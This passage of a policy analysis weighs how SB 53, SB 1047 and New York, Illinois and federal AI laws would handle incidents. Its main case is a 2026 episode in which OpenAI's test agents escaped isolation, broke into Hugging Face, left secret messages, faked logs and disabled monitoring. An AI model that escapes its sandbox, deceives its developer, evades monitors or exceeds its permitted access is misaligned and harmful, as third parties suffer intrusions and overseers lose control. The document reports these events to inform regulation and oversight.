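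Public enforcement picked up in 2025. The attorney general settled with the health website Healthline for $1.55 million, and the new agency fined Honda $632,500 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million. The Tractor Supply case started with one customer's complaint. The new agency and the end of the cure period may explain some of the increase, but both offices had also had several years to build cases, and companies no longer had an excuse for not knowing the rules.

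| | Illinois biometric law | California consumer privacy law |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The people whose data a company collects | Attorney general, joined by a specialist agency |
| Must anyone prove a loss? | No | Not for civil penalties |
| Sum per violation | $1,000, or $5,000 if reckless or willful | Up to $2,500, or $7,500 if intentional, as originally enacted |
| Chance to cure | None | Guaranteed for 30 days until 2023, now at the enforcer's discretion |
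| Main problem | Damages far out of proportion to the harm | Few public cases, and little reason to comply before a notice |

Settlement totals don't show which law made more companies comply, because they leave out companies that quietly corrected violations after California's letters and those that obtained proper consent because they had read about the White Castle case. But California's early record gives reason to doubt that an attorney general will enforce an AI law regularly just because the law allows it. The record also weakens the case for the trade groups' request for a guaranteed 60 days to correct violations of SB 53. A discretionary cure period, like the one California has now, could still protect an honest company that filed a report late.

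### From thousands of plants to a handful of developers

A regulator with 960 plants, as in Gujarat, has to leave most of them alone most of the time. SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, and visiting eight developers three times a year would take only 24 visits. The regulator would still have to choose which models, promises and records to examine. The evidence for letting inspectors follow their suspicions probably applies to those choices, but it gives little reason to leave whole companies uninspected.

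The small number of AI developers also makes the effect of one fine hard to predict. Shimshack and Ward studied only states with at least four large mills, partly to see how mills reacted to one another's fines. AI developers watch each other closely, so a single penalty might influence all of them, or the others might decide that it punished a mistake peculiar to one company. With so few companies, it could take many years to learn which is true.

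Privacy suits depend on people knowing that a company has dealt with them. White Castle's employees, for example, knew they were scanning their fingers. Nobody outside Larkfield could have known that its engineers had stopped reading logs, and the lapse did not violate any particular person's rights. A law could still let outsiders sue, but they would first need a way to discover the violation.

Pollution is also much easier to measure than AI risk. A mill has a numerical limit for each pollutant, and officials can compare its pollution with those limits every month. There is no agreed measure of how close a developer is to causing a catastrophe. The EPA's compliance labels also tracked pollution reasonably well. Among plants that make products such as wood and petroleum, the average damage from air pollution was about $895,000 a quarter for those in compliance and $5.9 million for high priority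 violators, according to Blundell and colleagues. Nobody yet knows whether a developer that files late or skips a log review is also more likely to build a dangerous model.

The greatest difference is how much harm a missed violation can do. When an inspector overlooks a dirty plant, the damage usually builds up over time and the next visit can stop it, so it is reasonable to punish a first offense lightly and a second one heavily. With a frontier model, the first serious offense could cause a catastrophe, and a harsher penalty for the next one would then be of little use. The EPA's system partly addresses this problem by making a plant a high priority violator immediately, whatever its history, if the violation is grave enough. An AI law that borrowed the idea would have to list such violations in advance, for example releasing a model that had failed the developer's own test for biological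 weapons.

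## What authorities can learn before harm occurs

An attorney general who intends to step in only in extreme cases must recognize those cases in time, but critics doubted from the start that SB 53 would draw enough evidence from the companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

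Officials in California can learn about a developer's conduct in five main ways:

| Channel | What it contains | Who receives it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | A short account of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Internal risk summary | The company's summary of its own assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets |
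| Whistleblower | Whatever the employee knows | Attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues | Whenever the employee decides to speak |
| Outside researcher | Mostly comparisons of published documents | Usually the public | Sometimes within days of a release |
| Subpoena | Documents and answers that the state demands | Attorney general | Weeks or months after a suspicion arises |

### Incident reports

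The Office of Emergency Services has an online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to obtain them. The office can choose whether to pass a report to the attorney general, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

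Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the local news site Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and none of these events triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

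This may have surprised people who relied on the bill's publicity. A press release from Senator Wiener's office on the California Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would have to report. Under the final act, most such events count as reportable incidents only after serious harm occurs.

A wider definition alone would not have informed the state quickly. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, as KQED reported, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. If the law had covered the attack and OpenAI had taken 15 days from its announcement to report it, the state would have received the report on 5 August, almost three weeks after Hugging Face made the breach public.

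The developer may also discover an incident late. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A company that doesn't watch its models closely will have little to report, even if the law defines incidents broadly.

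OpenAI has since asked California to fix part of this problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed in August that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the actions of Larkfield's agent, which attacked nobody outside the company.

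### Summaries of internal risk

The summaries that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services every three months are the only regular reports that specifically cover models used inside the company. Officials could therefore learn about risks from a system that the public has never seen. But the company chooses what to assess and writes the summary, and the act doesn't require it to submit the underlying test results.

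Suppose Larkfield concludes in its latest assessment that its internal agents pose little risk because engineers read the logs every day. It sends a summary of the assessment on 1 March. The engineers stop reading the logs the next day and don't resume for three weeks. The next summary isn't due until June, more than two months after the lapse ends, and even then Larkfield might repeat its original assumption if nobody has checked it.

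A knowingly false summary would violate the ban on misleading statements. But to enforce the ban, someone has to discover that the summary is false, and the public records exemption keeps outside experts from checking it against what they know. A summary can help an official decide which questions to ask, but it is a poor way to find out that a company has stopped following its own rules.

### Whistleblowers

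A whistleblower could tell the attorney general about Larkfield's unread logs on the first day, even though the lapse was not a critical safety incident. Whistleblowing is the most useful existing channel for learning about a broken promise that has hurt nobody.

Whistleblowing depends on a small number of people because the act protects only certain safety staff and excludes contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. A Larkfield programmer on another team who noticed the unread logs might not be protected.

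The criticism is fair, though the word "illusion" is a slight overstatement. Breaking a published safety framework now violates state law, so California's general whistleblower rules may protect some employees whom SB 53 leaves out. But an employee who needs a lawyer to find out which statute applies may keep quiet.

Employees also become freer to talk after they leave a company. On 5 October, recently departed employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the New York City Council that their former employers had a reckless culture, according to Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). Such testimony can persuade legislators to act, but an attorney general would need something more specific to bring a case, such as the date on which a company skipped a promised test.

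The experts who advised Newsom in the autumn recommended protecting contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The New York council is also considering giving whistleblowers a share of fines. An employee who received 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would get $300,000, which might not make up for a lost career in a small industry.

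### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The best-known public accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. OpenAI announced its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and by 10 February the group had accused the company of violating the law, which had taken effect only weeks earlier.

The allegation rested on OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

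OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

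The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous.

Part of this dispute is about the wording of OpenAI's framework, which outsiders can judge as well as anyone. It seems odd for OpenAI to benefit from its own unclear drafting, but a court may hesitate to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule. The other part is about whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies. Outsiders could see the company's conclusion, but to challenge it properly they would have needed the full results and perhaps their own access to the model.

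The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. By mid-November it had announced no penalty and no finding in OpenAI's favor. Secrecy can protect a company from being harmed by a weak accusation, but here it also leaves other developers unsure whether the state accepts a clarification published alongside a new model or expects the company to amend the framework first.

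Outside groups can come under pressure too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the founder of the Midas Project for their communications with lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit against Elon Musk and were meant to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. A small nonprofit has to spend time and money responding to such a demand.

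Researchers with access to models face milder pressure. Rif Saurous of the testing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The Midas Project had no such access, which is part of the reason it could be blunt.

### The attorney general's office and the subpoena dispute

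In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that his office was building expertise through a program on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Mediafax's report gives no staff numbers. The later complaint against OpenAI names eight state lawyers besides Bonta, so the office can put a sizable legal team on one case, but the list of lawyers doesn't show whether the office also has engineers who can read an agent's logs.

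The office also has a lot of other AI work. In January it opened an investigation into sexual images made with xAI's Grok, and it will have to enforce new California laws on companion chatbots and toys that contain chatbots. A skipped safety test at a frontier developer would have to compete for the office's attention with those cases, which involve children and visible victims.

States can share some of the work of investigating. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about topics such as advertising, minors and the handling of health data (Lyn 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Such a coalition lets a small office benefit from a large one's lawyers, although most of the listed topics concerned ordinary users rather than catastrophic risk.

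In September, Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times, and it served its subpoena around 1 October, about eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The subpoena also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information about the attack and its response, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He added that OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings.

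Six and a half weeks later, the attorney general gave a court a different account. According to the complaint, OpenAI had responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

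OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep doing so, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI company had found.

No court has decided who is right about the subpoenas. OpenAI has disclosed some important facts, including the number of incidents. It may have had good reasons for some redactions, for example if a message described a security hole that another organization hadn't yet fixed. But its public reply doesn't address the main complaint, that the state has the total but not the details behind it. Without those details, officials can't tell 80 harmless escapes from 79 harmless ones and a near disaster.

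A subpoena is a strong tool once officials know what to look for, and a judge can order a reluctant company to comply. But getting that order takes time, and under narrow enforcement the state might be arguing over documents while trying to show that a danger is imminent. Bonta's office was still asking the public for information after it filed the lawsuit.

### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), examines, a year after Newsom signed SB 53, how California should implement the law. The study supports the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own precautions and public bodies verify their claims. It finds that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since become documented problems. It concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and needs to ensure that the government receives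 enough information about serious incidents.

The people who worked on this study had reason to favor the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the study's writers, co-led the working group that inspired the law and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who served as an adviser, is now at OpenAI. Their support for the law's approach is therefore weaker evidence than their admission that the state isn't learning enough.

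People outside the government don't yet know how many incident reports developers have filed. The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the report will be anonymized and aggregated. Readers may learn the total, but they won't be able to check whether a particular company reported what it should have.

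The public record so far fits ARI's prediction well. A watchdog group raised the alarm over GPT-5.3-Codex, and a victim told OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Confidential reports may have prevented something serious without the public knowing, and the annual report may give some indication of that.

Collecting many more reports would create a different problem. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident reports, meaning the sorting of urgent ones from the rest, among the choices that will shape California's system for years. An invented example shows why. Suppose that eight developers each report 80 incidents a year, and that one of these 640 incidents is a true warning of catastrophe. A skilled analyst has a 90% chance of flagging the true warning, and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

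639 × 5% ≈ 32 false alarms

At best, the office would have about 33 flagged reports, only one of which pointed to a real danger. It couldn't sensibly sue or shut down a model over every report, but it could ask for the logs in all 33 cases if it had the right to see them and staff who understood them. Without that step, officials would either overreact to most warnings or learn to ignore them.

### What rare intervention requires every day

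On 18 November, California Governor Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, and the state would have to lift it once the immediate danger had passed.

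Under the same recommendations, licensed verification organizations would assess models throughout their development and give regulators unredacted findings. Developers would have to report a wider range of critical safety incidents, and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Together, these measures would give officials a source for the compelling evidence on which they must act. None of this is law yet. Legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra may be the one who signs whatever they pass.

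A state that wanted to punish developers only in extreme cases would still need most of these routine duties:

- Developers monitor their models during training, testing and internal use, and keep the records.
- They report losses of control and disabled safeguards even when nobody is hurt.
- Reports go to people with technical training, who must pass serious ones to the attorney general.
- An independent reviewer regularly compares the reports with the company's own records.
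- Contractors and former employees can speak up without fear of retaliation.

Monitoring also has limits. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators in September that agents work so fast and do so much that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This is the main reason for a reviewer to check the raw records instead of relying on what the company's monitoring has flagged.

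Supporters of narrow enforcement could accept the whole list and still hold their position on penalties. The state would gather information continuously and leave companies alone unless it found a grave danger. This design is coherent and would spare developers fines over precautions that experts still disagree about. But at a minimum, the state would also have to penalize companies for withholding reports or records, even when no danger is imminent. Otherwise the companies with the most to hide will withhold them, and the attorney general won't find out when a danger is imminent. Larkfield would then be fined for concealing that an agent had switched off its monitoring, though it might not be fined for leaving logs unread for three weeks.

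## The Hugging Face intrusion tested against each law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, and the known damage was limited. The intrusion was much more serious than a late report but far short of a catastrophe, and laws with different enforcement thresholds treat incidents of that severity very differently.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the safeguards that make the models refuse such work and tried to cut the tests off from the internet, but the models got out. From about 10 to 13 July, they attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never planned to release did most of this.

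Hugging Face noticed first. It stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July. (The attorney general's later complaint describes this differently, with OpenAI learning from Hugging Face that it had lost control.)

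About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and some of them copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they also used four accounts on other companies' services. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reported any injuries, or damage close to $1 billion.

On 26 May, weeks before the intrusion, an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block access. A team inside OpenAI noticed such cases late that month, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of those cases, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests soon afterward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The timing matters legally because deadlines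 for incident reports usually run from the day a company learns of a problem.

### SB 1047, if Newsom had signed it

SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI and, very probably, the research model. The bill applied to models above its cost and computing thresholds even if the developer never released them. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most capable models at the time.

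The final text from the California Legislature gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a search for test answers did not increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But its agents had gained the equivalent of administrator control over several groups of another company's servers, so a court would probably have found the intrusion reportable.

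If OpenAI learned of the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, two days after it disclosed the incident publicly. The 72-hour period also started when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the forbidden internet connections seen in late May were enough, OpenAI would have had to warn the state by early June, more than a month before the attack, when a report would have been much more useful. This is harder to argue, since a few such connections might not have demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster.

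To win a penalty, the state would first have had to prove that OpenAI violated the bill, because an escape alone was not a violation. The ban on using a dangerous model exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". The state could have argued that OpenAI's evaluation was unreasonable, or relied on the duties to take reasonable care and follow a safety protocol, which had no such exception. Its best evidence would have been OpenAI's decision to restart the tests after agents had reached the internet.

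OpenAI would have had a decent defense under SB 1047. The bill would have required courts to compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its rivals, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts that summer.

The state would also have had to show that the violation caused harm or an imminent danger. This condition would probably not have protected OpenAI, because it covered any theft or harm to property, however small. The agents took credentials and private data, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines they had compromised. If a court treated data as property, that would have been enough for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

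The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction requiring OpenAI, for example, to isolate its tests properly before running any more.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 was in force in July. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and the research model was very probably a frontier model. OpenAI had not released the model, but the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development as well as its deployment.

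*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. California's Office of Emergency Services had already told legislators that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The office may be right about reporting, though its conclusion is open to doubt. The claim about enforcement goes too far, because a developer can owe a penalty for breaking its own safety framework even when it has nothing to report.

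The California Legislature's text lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Only one, a model's deception of its developer, could apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because the others require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The deception would also have to fall outside the act's exception for certain evaluations and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

There is good evidence of deception. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of the independent investigation. They also bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

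The statute's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit this behavior, meaning the deception of the developer. Some summaries make the exception sound broader. Mission Local, for example, described reportable incidents as ones that happen "outside of an evaluation", which would exclude anything a model did during a test. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and as KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". OpenAI could reply that asking a model to hack, with its safeguards reduced, invites it to defeat controls. That reply would not cover the agents' first known message to one another, which came during a training run in May.

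The main obstacle is the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. The act names an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. But the agents took a limited amount of data in pursuit of a trivial goal, so an official could reasonably doubt that the incident showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe as the act defines it.

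A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but the same answer would apply to an ordinary hack, and the argument for reporting this incident rests on the agents' deception of OpenAI. LawAI wrote that it was "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. LawAI's reading seems better, and a court could disagree with the office.

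If the event was reportable, the 15 days ended on 4 August. OpenAI's public announcement would not have satisfied the duty, because the act requires a report to the office.

Under this definition, an agent that attacks a stranger's servers without deceiving its developer is not reportable unless the attack injures someone or causes a catastrophe. This is odd, because an agent that hides its actions from its developer can be reportable even if it hurts nobody.

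### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, two critics, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, suggested to Fortune (2026) that the company had crossed one of its own red lines. Both thought the research model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Johnson noted that the model had worked independently over a weekend, trying different ways to break in and combining several previously unknown security flaws.

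If they were right, and OpenAI lacked the safeguards its framework required for such a model, it may have violated SB 53. But the attack may have been the first clear proof of what the model could do. If a company promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level, it is not clear that it can be punished for discovering too late that the model has reached that level.

It is also uncertain which document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The website TensorFeed reports that OpenAI now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance and treats the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. If that was already true in July, breaking the Preparedness Framework might not have violated SB 53. TensorFeed is a weak source for a point this important, but a court would have to settle which document applies before considering anything else.

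OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May could be a more promising basis for a case. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it manages the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If OpenAI's framework promised that staff would pass such warnings to the security team, the company might have broken that promise, because the warnings from late May apparently did not reach the leaders who needed them in July. OpenAI could answer that a test is not "internal use", a term the act doesn't define.

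The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research can't resolve this. At OpenAI's request, the two groups agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it responded. The period they could study also excludes May, whether it ran from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports, or from 26 June to 13 July, as Mission Local reports.

Even a successful case under SB 53 would bring only a penalty. In November the attorney general used California's general law to seek changes in OpenAI's conduct.

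### New York, Illinois and the federal draft

The New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until 2027. If they had applied in July, the reporting question would have been much the same as in California. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, any report would have been due by 23 July, 12 days before California's deadline. Either state could also have sought a penalty if OpenAI had broken its own framework. It is unclear whether a judge could have ordered changes under either act.

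Illinois's compulsory audits could have made more difference than its penalties. Because OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access voluntarily, it could limit what they examined. An Illinois auditor is entitled to whatever it reasonably needs to check compliance. An audit covering the spring should have included the May warnings, though a yearly audit might still have come too late.

The draft Great American AI Act would have gone further. Because its reviewers would judge whether precautions were adequate, they could have criticized the test environment even if OpenAI had kept every promise. The possible penalty is also much larger. If a single violation had lasted from 26 May, when an agent reached the internet, until the alert on 19 July, the maximum would have been:

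55 days × $1 million = $55 million

The table shows how each law would have treated the intrusion if it had been in force. "Arguable" means a court could reasonably decide either way.

| Law | Are the developer and model covered? | Is the event reportable? | Is a penalty available? | Could a court order changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Very probably | Probably | Arguable: the state must prove a violation that caused theft, harm to property or imminent danger | Yes, if OpenAI violated the bill |
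| SB 53 (in force) | Very probably | Arguable: the state says no | Arguable: depends on OpenAI's framework, or on whether it had to report | Not under this act |
| Amended RAISE Act (from 2027) | Very probably | Arguable, for the same reasons | Arguable, for the same reasons | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Very probably | Arguable, for the same reasons | Arguable, but an audit could supply evidence | Unclear |
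| Great American AI Act (draft) | Probably | Unclear | Arguable: up to $1 million a day for each violation | Unclear |

The vetoed bill did well in this comparison, even though it came closest to narrow enforcement. It restricted penalties more than SB 53 does but required reports of more kinds of incidents. A law can therefore limit when the state may punish and still require early warnings.

### Wiener's view

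Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He also said that people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong. He is probably right about reporting, based on the bill's text. His claim is weaker if he means that a penalty would have followed, because the state would still have had to prove a violation.

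Calvin argued that SB 1047's audits and other duties could have helped prevent losses of control such as this attack. That is plausible, but compulsory audits would have begun only in 2026 and might not have reached OpenAI's test environment by July.

Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolved. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

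In early September, Wiener joined the sponsors of the New York and Illinois acts, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, in asking AI companies to negotiate a shared agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the three lawmakers said AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the agreement to replace legislation, but their request suggests they did not think their three state laws were enough.

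### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Engadget reported that OpenAI also wanted the act to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls. OpenAI had lobbied against the act a year earlier.

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer described a further duty that he said the company had advocated in California (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It would require a developer to promptly notify the victim in writing if its model got past another organization's security without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

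Hugging Face would have learned little from such a notice by 21 July, but a notice could matter more to victims that don't know what attacked them. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed, according to Mission Local. An attorney general would also need reports to spot a pattern across several victims, because a notice to the victim doesn't inform the state.

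The request also drew suspicion from Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. He said new monitoring rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had itself warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs. California could avoid most of this problem by applying the new duties only to large developers, as it already does with safety frameworks.

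No amendment to SB 53 had become law by 18 November, when Newsom released his own recommendations. Lehane's September post endorsed four other California bills, including the two on auditors that Newsom signed that month, but none of them made the change OpenAI had asked for in August.

### Why the outcome might have been correct

Supporters of narrow enforcement could say that the law worked as it should. Nobody died, Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed training runs and tightened its controls without being fined. OpenAI also published an account of its own mistakes, which it might have been slower to do if it had faced a penalty. Hugging Face could still sue over its losses. On this view, the state should use its powers only when a company causes a disaster or refuses to stop one.

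They can add that the attack happened even though SB 53 already allowed a penalty for breaking a safety framework. The case therefore doesn't prove that earlier fines would have prevented it. The $1 million maximum may have been too small to matter, but one event isn't enough evidence of that either.

This defense is reasonable about punishment but much less convincing about the state's ability to intervene in an emergency. If agents roaming through another company's servers count as an imminent danger, that danger began around 10 July. Agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network on 19 July, when the company began shutting down the tests, and OpenAI did not link its models to the Hugging Face intrusion until the following day. Even with every power that narrow enforcement allows, an attorney general could not have acted in time, because nobody who knew whose agents they were had recognized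 the danger.

The limited damage also owed a good deal to the agents' goal, which was to find test answers. They kept going after some of them had recognized that they were probably acting without authorization. With the same access, agents pursuing a more destructive goal could have done far more harm over the same weekend.

SB 53 failed most clearly on reporting. By the state's interpretation, the act did not require OpenAI to tell officials, even after the attack, that its agents were bypassing its controls.

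## What a narrow AI law leaves to general law

SB 53 barely applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it under laws that apply to every business in the state. On 16 November 2026, he asked the San Francisco Superior Court to penalize the company and order it to change its conduct. Those laws remain available even if an AI statute restricts its own enforcement, so such restrictions may not reduce enforcement much overall.

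### The complaint against OpenAI

The heading of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls.

Under the UCL, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the harm unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and people online could outweigh their value to society.

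Besides the Hugging Face incident, the state bases both claims on intrusions into code repositories, websites and government databases, including Australian ones in June, and on an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also cites the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted, although IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports and not separately confirmed cyberattacks.

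Bonta wants injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation he proves.

The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), does not mention SB 53, and neither does the heading or introduction of the complaint. The case may still rely on SB 53, because a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute, and the state need not name that statute in the heading. In September, Bonta's office had listed SB 53 together with consumer protection law as its means of holding AI companies accountable.

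One of the state's allegations, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", would fit SB 53 well. If those policies were part of OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53, ignoring them would itself be a violation. In the introduction, however, the state uses the failure as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. It may have preferred this approach because it can win without settling which of OpenAI's documents is the legally binding framework, and because SB 53 does not provide for injunctions.

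OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem common to the industry, according to CBS News. It also told the Associated Press that it had created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. On 22 November, Bonta promoted the suit in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

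The complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defense, since a company usually can't excuse a misleading statement by showing that its rivals made similar ones. It is more relevant to whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable. If every careful developer has lost control of agents, OpenAI can argue that no known precaution would have prevented the loss of control. The state's best answer would be that OpenAI had warnings before the attack, because a company that misses warning signs can be careless even if accidents are common in its industry.

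### What the state must prove

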